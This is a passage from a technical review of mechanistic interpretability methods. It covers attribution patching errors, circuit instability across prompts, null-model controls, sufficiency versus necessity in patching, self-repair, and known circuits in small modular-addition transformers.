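Researchers rank neurons by gradient because patching them all individually takes too much compute. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each one from two forward passes and one backward pass. It uses the gradient at the clean activation, which treats the rest of the network as linear. Kramár and colleagues use these estimates only to choose candidates, then patch the top-ranked ones to measure their effects directly. This removes false positives, but it can't recover an important neuron that the estimate ranked near the bottom. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of such misses.

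One source of error in the gradient estimate is saturation, where a curve is almost flat at the clean value. Suppose an attention weight is a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) of some input, and the corrupted prompt changes that input from 6 to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the estimated drop is 8 × 0.0025, or 0.02. Kramár and colleagues found that saturation mainly affects the queries and keys, which determine where an attention head attends. Their correction recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for later steps. An MLP neuron can have the same problem indirectly if its effect passes through a saturated head or a later neuron.

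The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the score directly by 1.00 and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the effect through later layers by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues repeat the estimate while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, then average the absolute values of the results, so that the two paths no longer cancel in every estimate.

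They apply both corrections in a method called AtP\*. To check for remaining misses, they patch random subsets of the low-ranked components together. If these patches have little effect, probably no component with a large effect was ranked too low. This check is also useful for premise 4 because it tests the neurons that the search discarded. It helps distinguish a list that is short because those neurons do little from one that is short because their effects were badly estimated.

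The estimates can be averaged over prompts with or without their signs. If the signs are kept, a neuron that helps on half the prompts and hurts equally on the other half has an average effect of zero. Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values instead, so such a neuron stays near the top and is less likely to be missed. However, a high rank then no longer means that the neuron helps the behaviour on average.

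### Different data, different circuits

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that researchers should treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and report its uncertainty. They studied connections between components, not individual neurons. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching a connection often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. When they estimated the effects with attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so the estimates added noise to effects that already varied.

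Méloux and colleagues resampled their prompts with replacement 100 times and repeated the search each time to see how much the resulting circuit changed. They did this in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B. The average overlap between circuits was 0.56, where 1 means identical. At that level, two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72.

New datasets built the same way gave a higher overlap of 0.79, so part of the instability may come from resampling, which repeats some prompts and typically leaves out more than a third. *Certified Circuits* (2026) also describes discovered circuits as highly unstable when researchers swap in different examples of the same concept.

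Changing the search settings could matter even more. For a date-comparison task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one combination of settings produced a circuit whose overlap with the team's reference circuit was only 0.09. However, some of the circuits compared were poor to begin with. On the indirect-object task, the same model's circuits had between 3 and 12 connections and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Searches can be expected to give different results when the circuits they find don't work, so these differences are weaker evidence about the stability of good circuits.

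A better ranking can remove some of the variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* replaces integrated gradients with conductance, which weights the gradient at each step by how far the activation moved in that step. In a constructed example, one branch of a network changes the output by 2/3 and another by 1, but integrated gradients gives the first a score about 11% higher. Conductance ranks them correctly. In tests on four models, circuits found with conductance overlapped between samples at least as much as those found with integrated gradients, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful.

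Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. This is a sensible test for prompt noise, but even perfect stability is not evidence that a mechanism is small. In the invented block with fixed effects, every resample would return the same ten neurons.

### Random neurons and null models

The most common control compares the chosen neurons with one random set of the same size. A single random set is easy to beat and doesn't show how much such sets vary.

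A position paper from the same group, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), gives a formula for how much a given number of draws can show. If a researcher draws B controls and c of them score at least as well as the real result, then

p = (1 + c) / (B + 1)

where p estimates the probability of doing this well under the control condition. With one control, p can't be lower than 0.5. With 20 it can reach 0.048, and with 100 it can reach 0.01.

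Drawing more random sets helps, especially if their neurons match the chosen ones in layer, token position and size of activation change. Without matching, the control may show only that neurons with large activations have large effects when patched. Matched sets, like the shuffled communities Shilov and colleagues used in Llama 3.1 8B, are also a fairer test of whether the particular choice of neurons matters.

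Random sets still don't correct for sorting, because a search selected the best neurons but not the random ones. In the invented block, ten random neurons recover about 0.003 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The ten best recover 0.6, more than nine standard deviations higher, so they would beat all of a thousand random sets.

A stronger control repeats the whole search on a null model, a system that lacks the mechanism. The position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running interpretability methods on such systems, for example networks with random weights. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many regions without correcting for their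 number.

The paper's own experiments use probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations, so they don't measure how often neuron patching goes wrong. They do show how much the choice of baseline can matter. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, probes on the middle layers were still better than those on the random copies.

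For a neuron search, the choice of null model determines which explanation the control can exclude:

| Control | What a clear win excludes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| One random set | Very little | Chance, sorting |
| Many matched random sets | The chosen neurons are typical for their layer and activation change | Sorting |
| Same search with shuffled labels | The list reflects noise in the prompts | Stable effects spread over many neurons |
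| Same search in an untrained model | Any network of this shape would give an equally short list | Concentration that training produces for other reasons |

To shuffle the labels, a researcher can swap the clean and corrupted inputs in a random half of the pairs, then run the same search and score its best set. The average gap will then be close to zero, so the comparison should use changes in logits, not recovery percentages. This control detects neurons that rank highly by luck, but it would not detect the invented block if the block's effects were fixed. Swapping the pairs would cancel those effects, so the real search would still look impressive by comparison.

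Comparison with an untrained model addresses that case, because an untrained model's neurons can also push the score in both directions. But its gap between "are" and "is" may be tiny, which again makes recovery unreliable. Comparing the top ten neurons' share of the gross effect avoids dividing by the gap. If that share is similar in the trained and untrained models, the short list is not evidence that training concentrated the behaviour in a few neurons.

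A partly trained checkpoint is often a better match, because its activations already resemble those of a language model. In the Pythia models that Yao and colleagues studied, agreement appeared within the first 2% of training, so a checkpoint from just before it appeared would be a natural choice. The same search could run on both checkpoints, with the same prompts and number of neurons.

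## Whether the neurons are sufficient, necessary or one set among several

Premise 5 is that the model relies on the chosen neurons in its ordinary runs. Denoising can't establish this because it tests whether the neurons are sufficient in a corrupted run. Noising tests whether they are necessary in a clean run. The two tests often give different results, and several sets of neurons may pass both.

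### When either neuron is enough

Suppose a score depends on two neurons, a and b:

y = min(1, a + b)

Suppose the score is min(1, a + b), where a and b are the activations of two neurons. Both are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, so the clean score is 1 and the corrupted score is 0. Restoring a in the corrupted run gives min(1, 1 + 0) = 1, which is full recovery, and restoring b does the same. Setting a to 0 in the clean run gives min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so removing a doesn't change the score, and neither does removing b. Each neuron is therefore sufficient but not necessary, although removing both lowers the score to 0.

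If the score is a × b, as in the earlier illustration with g and s, the results are reversed, so each neuron is necessary and neither is sufficient. The two tests agree when the score is the average of a and b.

| Score | Recovery from restoring a | Recovery from restoring both | Loss from removing a | Loss from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a × b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
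| (a + b) / 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The tests disagree because they put the other neuron in different states. Denoising measures the effect of a while b has its corrupted value, and noising measures it while b has its clean value. Restoring a in the corrupted run and removing b from the clean run produce the same state, with a at 1 and b at 0. In this model, "a is sufficient" and "b is unnecessary" are therefore the same observation. A real model has thousands of other neurons, so the two experiments rarely produce identical states, but the tests disagree for the same reason.

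Heimersheim and Nanda describe the min(1, a + b) case as an OR gate and recommend denoising for it, because noising one neuron at a time would find neither neuron. Both results also depend on the contrast between the two runs, since neither test can detect a neuron that has the same activation in both.

### A theorem about patching and ablation

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proved that patching and ablation can disagree even when components simply add up. In a simplified version of his model, the answer depends on whether a score s is positive or negative:

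s(x) = c + β₁α₁(x) + β₂α₂(x) + … + βₙαₙ(x)

Here αᵢ(x) is the activation of component i on input x, βᵢ is its effect on the score per unit of activation, and c is the contribution of everything else. Suppose input A has a positive score and input B a negative one. Patching component i from A into the run on B changes the score by βᵢ(αᵢ(A) − αᵢ(B)), which depends on how much its activation differs between the inputs. Removing the component from the run on B changes the score by −βᵢαᵢ(B), which depends only on its activation on B. By the theorem, neither quantity limits the other.

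Khemais gives an example with two or more components. Each has an activation of 1 on A and −0.5 on B, every β is 1, and the score on B is −1. Patching any one component raises the score by 1.5 to 0.5, which is sufficient to flip the answer. Removing any one raises the score by only 0.5 to −0.5, which leaves the answer unchanged. Khemais attributes this difference to redundancy.

The example also shows how much the result depends on counting flipped answers. With two components, the scores on A and B are 2 and −1, a gap of 3. Patching one component into the run on B recovers 1.5, half the gap, which raises the score to 0.5 and flips the answer. Noising the same component in the run on A removes 1.5, but the score only falls to 0.5, so the answer doesn't change. The two interventions change the score by the same amount, but only patching flips the answer because the score on A started further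 from zero. With ten components, the gap is 15 and each patch recovers only 10% of it, yet each would still flip the answer.

Real transformers are not additive in this way. Ablating an attention head, for example, changes the input to the MLP block in the same layer. Khemais measured this interaction in small transformers trained on a synthetic task. Across 39 ablations, the additive model's predictions tended to be worse when the interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83). In the first 14 ablations, a clean cut-off seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones, but it disappeared when he added the other 25.

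### A behaviour recovered through a layer it bypasses

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, found neurons that were sufficient but not necessary in two-layer transformers. Each prompt contained four strings of five symbols, each followed by a label, and then a fifth string for the model to label. Within each prompt, the label was always the string's first symbol or always its last, so the model had to infer the rule from the examples. In one training schedule, 90% of the early prompts used the last-symbol rule, and the proportion fell gradually to half.

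After this training, the last-symbol rule hardly depended on attention in the second layer. Mean-ablating that attention block left accuracy on the last-symbol rule at 99.1% but reduced accuracy on the first-symbol rule to about 2%. Bruijns and colleagues concluded that the last-symbol answer bypasses the block and reaches the output mostly through the second layer's MLP.

Their denoising experiment seems to contradict this. They corrupted the input by relabelling the four examples according to the other rule, leaving the strings unchanged. Accuracy on the original last-symbol answer fell from 98.4% to 2.8%. They then restored parts of the second layer's attention block. An attention head uses keys to select which positions to read and values to determine what to copy from them. Restoring only the keys recovered 39% of the lost accuracy, only the values 19%, and both 100%. Restoring the input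 to the MLP block recovered 89%.

Bruijns and colleagues explain that the attention block can solve the task but doesn't need to, because the first layer has already written the answer where the MLP block can read it. Restoring the keys and values also gives the attention block whatever the first layer computed from the correct labels, so the block can overcome the wrong answer in the rest of the network. The model's accuracy in clean runs barely depends on this ability.

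Whether a second route existed depended on how the model had been trained, so the disagreement between denoising and ablation doesn't come from the architecture or the task. When the two rules were equally common throughout training, only 22 of 100 models learned both rules well. In those models, restoring the keys alone recovered 99% of last-symbol accuracy, and restoring the MLP's input recovered almost nothing. Ablating the attention block reduced accuracy on the last-symbol rule to 42.9%, so denoising and ablation both pointed to that block.

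### Components that take over after an ablation

Both neurons in min(1, a + b) are active in the clean run, but some components do little until an experimenter removes another component, and then take over part of its work. Researchers call this self-repair or the Hydra effect (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). Wang and colleagues had already found an example in GPT-2 small, where backup heads became active after the name mover heads were ablated.

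Self-repair is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda quote a figure from the Hydra work of about 0.7 for the fraction of the lost effect that is restored. At that rate, ablating a component that adds 2 to the right answer's logit lowers the logit by only about 0.6. A neuron can therefore contribute most of the right answer's logit in every ordinary run and still look fairly unimportant under noising. For premise 5, a large loss is good evidence that the model relies on a neuron, but a small loss is weak evidence that it doesn't.

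Self-repair can also look the same as a very different arrangement, which *The Hydra Effect* calls erasure. In the paper's example, one component's activation x normally equals an input u, and a later component adds f, so that y = x + f. Suppose u is 3. In self-repair, f is normally 0 but becomes 3 if x changes. In erasure, f is always −x, so y is always 0.

| | Normal output | x set to 0 | f set to 0 | Both set to 0 |
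|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Erasure | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Setting x to 0 leaves the output unchanged under both erasure and self-repair. Concluding that x is unnecessary would be correct under erasure, where x never affects the output, but misleading under self-repair, where x normally supplies all of it. Removing only the later component distinguishes the two cases, because this changes the output under erasure but not under self-repair.

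*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds backups by removing a known circuit and looking for components that were weak before but become important afterwards. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that earlier studies found compensating components by ablating something and ranking the rest by how much they changed, which doesn't explain why those components respond. It describes zero, mean and resampling ablation as different doses, whose size varies from prompt to prompt. On this view, a single ablation measures the response at only one dose, and a backup that responds to a large change may not respond to a small one.

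### A layer that seemed to matter only on corrupted input

An exploratory experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B produced a more puzzling result. The prompt names four fruits, counts three of them and leaves the model to name the fourth. The right answer is "Mango" on the clean prompt and "Orange" on the corrupted one. The logit difference, "Mango" minus "Orange", was 9.35 on the clean prompt and −10.72 on the corrupted one. Patching the output of layer 12's attention block recovered 79.9% of the gap.

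Setting the same block to zero in the clean run left 92.6% of the clean score. Doing the same in the corrupted run moved the score from −10.72 to 0.08. The experimenter concluded that the block is redundant on clean input and essential only on corrupted input.

However, the corrupted prompt is an ordinary prompt with a different right answer, and the block helps the model give that answer. Without the block, the two scores are about 8.66 and 0.08, so the gap between the "Mango" and "Orange" prompts shrinks by more than half, from 20.07 to 8.58. The loss was hard to see in the clean run because zeroing the block also pushed both scores towards "Mango", which nearly cancelled it. This is only one pair of prompts, but it shows why a necessity test should include prompts with each answer.

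The experiment also found two heads in this layer that followed a pattern close to a × b. Each recovered 17.2% when patched separately, but they recovered 74.8% when patched together. Ranking the heads by their individual recovery would have greatly understated their combined effect.

### How many of twelve neurons it takes

A group of neurons can also be larger than its effect requires. Yavuz investigated this with 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" To answer "Scar", a model has to get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to his father's killer. Yavuz tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They knew almost every individual step but answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 questions correctly.

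He kept the questions for which a model got both steps and the full question right with a margin of at least 1. The margin is the logit of the right answer's first token minus the logit of the intermediate answer's first token, here "Scar" minus "Simba". For each question he selected twelve neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with those from the first step alone, "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?" He counted the answer as flipped if "Simba" then had a higher logit than "Scar", and repeated the test for all 4,096 subsets of the twelve.

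| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by all twelve neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Generated answer begins with the intermediate answer | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Flipped by twelve random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest flipping subset, median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Smallest flipping subset for *The Lion King* | 4 | 8 | 7 |
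| Flipped questions with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Flipping an answer never required patching all twelve neurons, and sometimes required only one. For *The Lion King*, the effect grew smoothly as more neurons were patched. The experimenter chose the number twelve, and Goodfire's group size of 18 may also have been a choice.

In many cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. This happened much more often when the model was less confident. Among the 28 flipped questions from all three models, Yavuz found disjoint subsets for 13 of the 15 with a clean margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin.

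Simple arithmetic could produce this pattern. Suppose each of twelve neurons lowers the margin by 1 when patched. If the clean margin is 3, any four neurons will flip the answer, and the twelve contain three separate groups of four. If the clean margin is 7, flipping the answer takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must share at least four. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, but the answer seems to have several independent causes in the first case and a common core in the second.

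If effects add up, two disjoint subsets can each flip an answer only when the full group lowers the margin by more than twice its clean value. In Yavuz's experiment, the median drop was 1.52 times the clean margin in Qwen, where disjoint subsets were least common, 1.89 times in Llama and 1.82 times in Gemma. The effects were only roughly additive, so disjoint subsets could sometimes each flip an answer even when the drop was less than twice the clean margin.

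Yavuz's result shows several ways to turn "Scar" into "Simba", but not that the model has several ways to arrive at "Scar". Disjoint subsets that flip an answer are not spare copies of the mechanism that produces it. The patch disrupts a correct answer, so it resembles the removal column in the earlier table. Removing either neuron breaks the output in a × b, where both are necessary, but has no effect in min(1, a + b), where each can replace the other.

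The patch raised the intermediate answer's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the right answer's by 3.7, so it seems to have had two effects. To see how much of this was specific to the question, Yavuz patched in activations from a different two-step question. The margin still fell by 85% to 92% of its clean value, about half the drop from the matching activations. Part of the original effect was therefore general disruption, and he doesn't claim that the neurons encode only the intermediate answer. They are still more specific than the nearly constant neurons in his first study.

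Rephrasing a question left the ranking of the subsets almost the same, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. But on other two-step questions, using activations from each question's own first step, the same neurons lowered the margin by only 9% to 18% of its clean value. A group chosen for *The Lion King* is therefore mostly specific to *The Lion King* rather than a general mechanism for two-step questions.

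The study is small, with at most eleven questions per model, and its interventions were only at the last token. Its selection method favoured neurons with strong individual effects, so it may have missed neurons that matter only in combination. Each group had only one random control, and rounding noise reached 0.5 logits in some runs. Yavuz chose the margin cut-off of 4 after seeing the Qwen results, and the questions answered less confidently may differ from the others in other ways.

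Another weakness of the disjoint subsets is that Yavuz identified them by the margin and did not check whether the model would generate the intermediate answer. He did check four subsets of four neurons for *The Lion King* in Qwen, and each made the model answer "Simba", but all four shared the same two neurons.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Yavuz could test every subset only because he had already reduced the model to twelve candidates. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) avoided that restriction in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by studying networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible subnetwork by itself, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. On average, the neurons in each of the 85 could be interpreted as logic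 gates in about 536 different ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations, each a combination of circuit and interpretation, rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. The number fell when the team trained a network to compute up to four logic gates at once, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

These counts show that a sufficiency test can rule out little, but they don't mean that a network contains 85 separate mechanisms. A subnetwork passed if it gave the right outputs by itself, whether or not the full network depended on it. The counts could include both a working circuit and a larger one that contains it. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would solve the problem, since a completely different explanation might need only one more neuron.

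In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for alternative sets of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that could each perform a task with all other connections set to zero. After finding one set, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections. On the indirect-object task, this gave two sets of 1,158 and 1,289 connections. With either set alone, GPT-2 chose the right name every time, although the sets shared only 96 connections.

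Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance. It is very small, but two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 connections. Chen and colleagues say such alternatives exist because many different subsets of connections can have nearly the same total effect. For example, if four connections contribute 2, 3, 4 and 5, the pairs {2, 5} and {3, 4} both contribute 7. The number of possible subsets grows rapidly with the size of the model, and when a model scores one name clearly above the other, small differences in the total don't change its answer.

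They then looked for connections shared by all 20 sets and found only 11, but with those 11 alone the model chose the right name more than 90% of the time. The team reduced these to three connections, which form a path from the input through the first MLP block and a late attention head to the output. With only these three, accuracy was 86.7%. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

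Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the core has no indispensable components. No single connection is indispensable, but removing two of them makes the full model fail. Parts that seem unnecessary when removed one at a time can be necessary together, as in min(1, a + b).

When the team prohibited all three connections, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. It did find working circuits after they divided the prompts by the order of the names. However, in prompts with a fixed order, the right name is always in the same place. A circuit could succeed by copying the name in that place without detecting which name appears twice, so these may be circuits for an easier task.

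The choice of score also affected how similar the circuits were. With a different search method, the lowest overlap between circuits from different random seeds was 0.06 when the search scored circuits only on the right answer. The lowest overlap was 0.34 when circuits had to match the model's probabilities over its whole vocabulary, a stricter test that fewer circuits pass.

Makou and colleagues also found circuits with different structures but concluded that they shared a mechanism. In their main task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They chose the tokens from four frequency bands or from a mixture and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits for rare tokens contained more connections than circuits for common ones, which might suggest that the model copies rare tokens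 differently.

The evidence did not support this. Connections found only with one band's tokens also improved performance on the other bands. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared across most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with tokens from the same band returned different circuits. To check the method, the team trained small transformers on a task with two rules that relied on different components, and the method detected a functional difference. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave the same overall result as the copying task.

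Their tests could miss very small differences in accuracy and did not cover individual token positions or features inside a component. Preserving every outgoing connection from a selected component, instead of only the selected ones, raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Patching a whole neuron is a similarly lenient test because it affects everything that reads from that neuron.

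The two papers share an author and disagree less than their titles suggest. Makou and colleagues studied how much circuits vary when the inputs change, while Chen and colleagues deliberately made circuits differ from one another. Even so, the 11 connections common to all 20 of their sets accounted for most of the performance on the task, much like the shared core in the Pythia models.

### Whether a circuit has to be unique

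Méloux and colleagues discuss the practical view that several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict or control the model. This is reasonable for circuits in the loose sense. But calling a set of neurons a circuit in the strict sense is a claim about how the model produces its output, so if several sets pass the same test, a researcher still has to find out why.

One possible reason is that the model really is redundant. In min(1, a + b), {a} and {b} are each sufficient, but neither is the whole mechanism. The mechanism consists of both neurons and the ceiling of 1, which together explain why removing one neuron has no effect. A researcher who reported only a would wrongly predict that the behaviour depends on it. The researcher should add b to the circuit rather than reject a because it has an alternative.

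This kind of redundancy is a property of the mechanism, and training can create it, as it did in the two-layer transformers that Bruijns and colleagues studied. On self-repair, *Conditional Co-Ablation* similarly argues that an explanation should cover how other components take over when an experimenter disrupts the main circuit. Requiring a circuit to be the only sufficient set would therefore exclude mechanisms that real models use.

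A lenient test can also produce alternative sets. To check for this, a researcher can remove one set from the otherwise intact model. If two sets can replace each other, the behaviour should survive the loss of either one and fail when both are removed. The two GPT-2 sets do not behave like this. Removing the first leaves more than 90% of the second in place, along with the rest of the model, but accuracy falls to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between two names.

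The search rewarded sets whose removal breaks the task, which partly explains this failure. The failure could also mean that some of the 96 shared connections are essential, or that the second set works only when everything else is set to zero. Neither explanation supports Chen and colleagues' stronger claim that the model contains several mechanisms that can each support the task independently.

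Some of the best neuron-level evidence for premise 5 comes from the agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues built in a billion-parameter Pythia model. Ablating this circuit removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb, so other components, including any backups, preserved only about a fifth of that preference.

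## Small transformers whose mechanism is known

In an ordinary language model, researchers have no known mechanism to check a proposed circuit against. Some very small transformers come close to allowing this check, because researchers have either worked out the algorithm in detail or built it in themselves. They can therefore test whether neurons with a high recovery score are in fact the circuit. But high recovery is also easier to get in a small model.

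### What small size changes

If every neuron contributed equally, ten neurons would recover about 2% of the gap in a model with 512 neurons, but only 0.002% in Llama 3.1 8B. Finding ten high-recovery neurons in a small model is therefore weaker evidence that the behaviour is concentrated.

In a one-layer transformer, only the output layer comes after the MLP block. If most of the signal passes through that block, patching all its neurons restores nearly the whole score, whatever mechanism set their activations. But this short path to the output also makes a result easier to verify. If the model has no normalisation step, each neuron adds a fixed multiple of its activation to each logit. A researcher can read the multiplier for each logit from the weights, and no later layer can compensate when the neuron is removed.

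Enumeration mainly helps with verification. Researchers can run every subset of a tiny network, as Méloux and colleagues did with their XOR networks, but 512 neurons have far too many subsets to run. Even then, researchers can often run every input. A model that adds two numbers below 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, so they don't have to rely on one corrupted prompt.

Small models also take little compute to retrain from many random seeds, so researchers can check whether a mechanism recurs. But a researcher could train many models and report only the one with the tidiest mechanism.

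### Five frequencies and 433 neurons

The best-studied case is modular addition, in which sums wrap round to 0 at a fixed number, like hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The training data contained 30% of the possible sums. The model memorised those first, and got nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This delayed jump in accuracy is known as grokking.

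According to their analysis, the model places each number on a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113. The algorithm has three steps:

1. The embedding converts a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the sine and cosine of 2πk(a + b)/113.
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), added up over several frequencies.

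The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. One frequency alone would separate the answers poorly. An answer off by 8 still scores 0.998 at k = 14, but it scores −0.990 at k = 35, so adding the two cosines rules it out. The trained model used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account with ablations. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits clearly increased the loss (the model's prediction error), while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%. The output weights read from the neurons along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing these directions made the model do worse than uniform guessing. Four more training runs also produced the algorithm, each with three or four frequencies, but the frequencies varied between runs.

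The mechanism therefore uses few frequencies but many neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation. Replacing these neurons' activations with their formulas increased the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Frequency 14 alone had 44 neurons. A list of the ten strongest neurons would omit most of the neurons involved and wouldn't show the simple pattern they share.

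Because the algorithm is known, we can also calculate the result of a patching experiment. Suppose the corrupted input increases b by d, and the score is the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted one. If the model follows the algorithm exactly and the five waves have equal weight, patching all the neurons of one frequency k recovers a share proportional to 1 − cos(2πkd/113).

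| Frequency | Recovery when b increases by 1 | Recovery when b increases by 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4% | 0.04% |
| 35 | 20% | 55% |
| 41 | 24% | 5% |
| 42 | 24% | 0.4% |
| 52 | 28% | 39% |

With a change of 8, the neurons for frequencies 35 and 52 recover about 95% of the gap. These two frequencies do separate the two answers, but they can't do the whole task. With only these two, an answer that is wrong by 13 would score 1.98 and the right answer 2, whereas with all five the scores would be 1.5 and 5. The neurons for the other three frequencies are needed to reject wrong answers that this pair of inputs doesn't test.

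### Corrections to the modular-addition account

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the original analysis showed what the MLP neurons compute together but not how they compute it. The later paper describes the MLP block as performing numerical integration, approximating an integral by adding up many small pieces. If that is right, it helps explain why each frequency has dozens of neurons, since a sum of only a few pieces would be a rough approximation.

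Researchers also disagree about the second step. In the original account, now called the Clock, the network adds angles, which requires multiplying sines and cosines. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that very similar networks often learn a different method, the Pizza, which treats a and b as arrows from the centre of the circle and adds the arrows. The sum lies along the line halfway between them, so its direction carries information about a + b. But its length depends on how far apart a and b are, and is almost zero when they are on opposite sides. Networks often ran several imperfect copies of this method in parallel.

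In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In their account, each neuron responds to a group of answers that are close together on its circle, and the right answer is where the groups overlap. They predicted that the number of frequencies would grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks closely matched this prediction.

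In a follow-up study, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded two of the trained networks from *The Clock and the Pizza*. In the one labelled a Clock, the inputs to the neurons formed the same disc shape as in the Pizza. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. They also describe the input to a first-layer neuron as a wave in a plus a wave in b, whereas Nanda and colleagues had fitted formulas that included products of waves. This difference may partly be because Nanda and colleagues fitted activations after the nonlinearity, which can itself create such products.

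The dispute isn't over. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied a measure from *The Clock and the Pizza* to networks trained with several learning rules, and every network scored between 0.976 and 0.990. The earlier paper had reported 0.85 for a Clock and 0.17 for a Pizza, so none of these networks looked like a Pizza on this measure. In the newer paper, the Clock's formula also explained 81% of the variance in the outputs of an artificial Pizza. A good fit to the outputs, such as the 95% that Nanda and colleagues reported, is therefore weak evidence about which method produced them.

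These corrections concern how the neurons work together, the subject of premise 6. None of them replaces the frequencies with a short list of neurons. Even in a one-layer model with known inputs and outputs, identifying the right units did not establish how they work together.

### Sparsity depends on the units

Modular multiplication shows how a compact mechanism can look diffuse when it is analysed using unsuitable frequencies. Earlier work found that networks trained on it use nearly all frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this work used frequencies suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition if each number is written as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The paper reports that, after the numbers are relabelled by their exponents,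 its one-layer transformer shows only a few frequencies and its neurons fall into clear groups.

Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, trained one-layer transformers on several tasks, including addition modulo 113. In gated MLP blocks, which compute each activation by multiplying two projections, individual neurons followed single frequencies less closely than in ordinary MLP blocks. The frequencies were still present in a small number of directions, each combining many neurons. Ranking neurons in such a model would make the computation look less orderly than it is.

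Gating doesn't rule out short neuron lists in larger models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, which also has gated blocks, still reached 86% accuracy on addition with only 28 neurons kept in its layer-18 block, compared with 95% for the intact model.

### Models with a built-in circuit

Tracr compiles short programs into tiny transformers, so their mechanism is known from the start, whereas researchers had to work out the mechanism for modular addition themselves. Miller and colleagues found that search algorithms can recover these compiled circuits perfectly, but appear to make mistakes if the answer key assumes different replacement values from the search.

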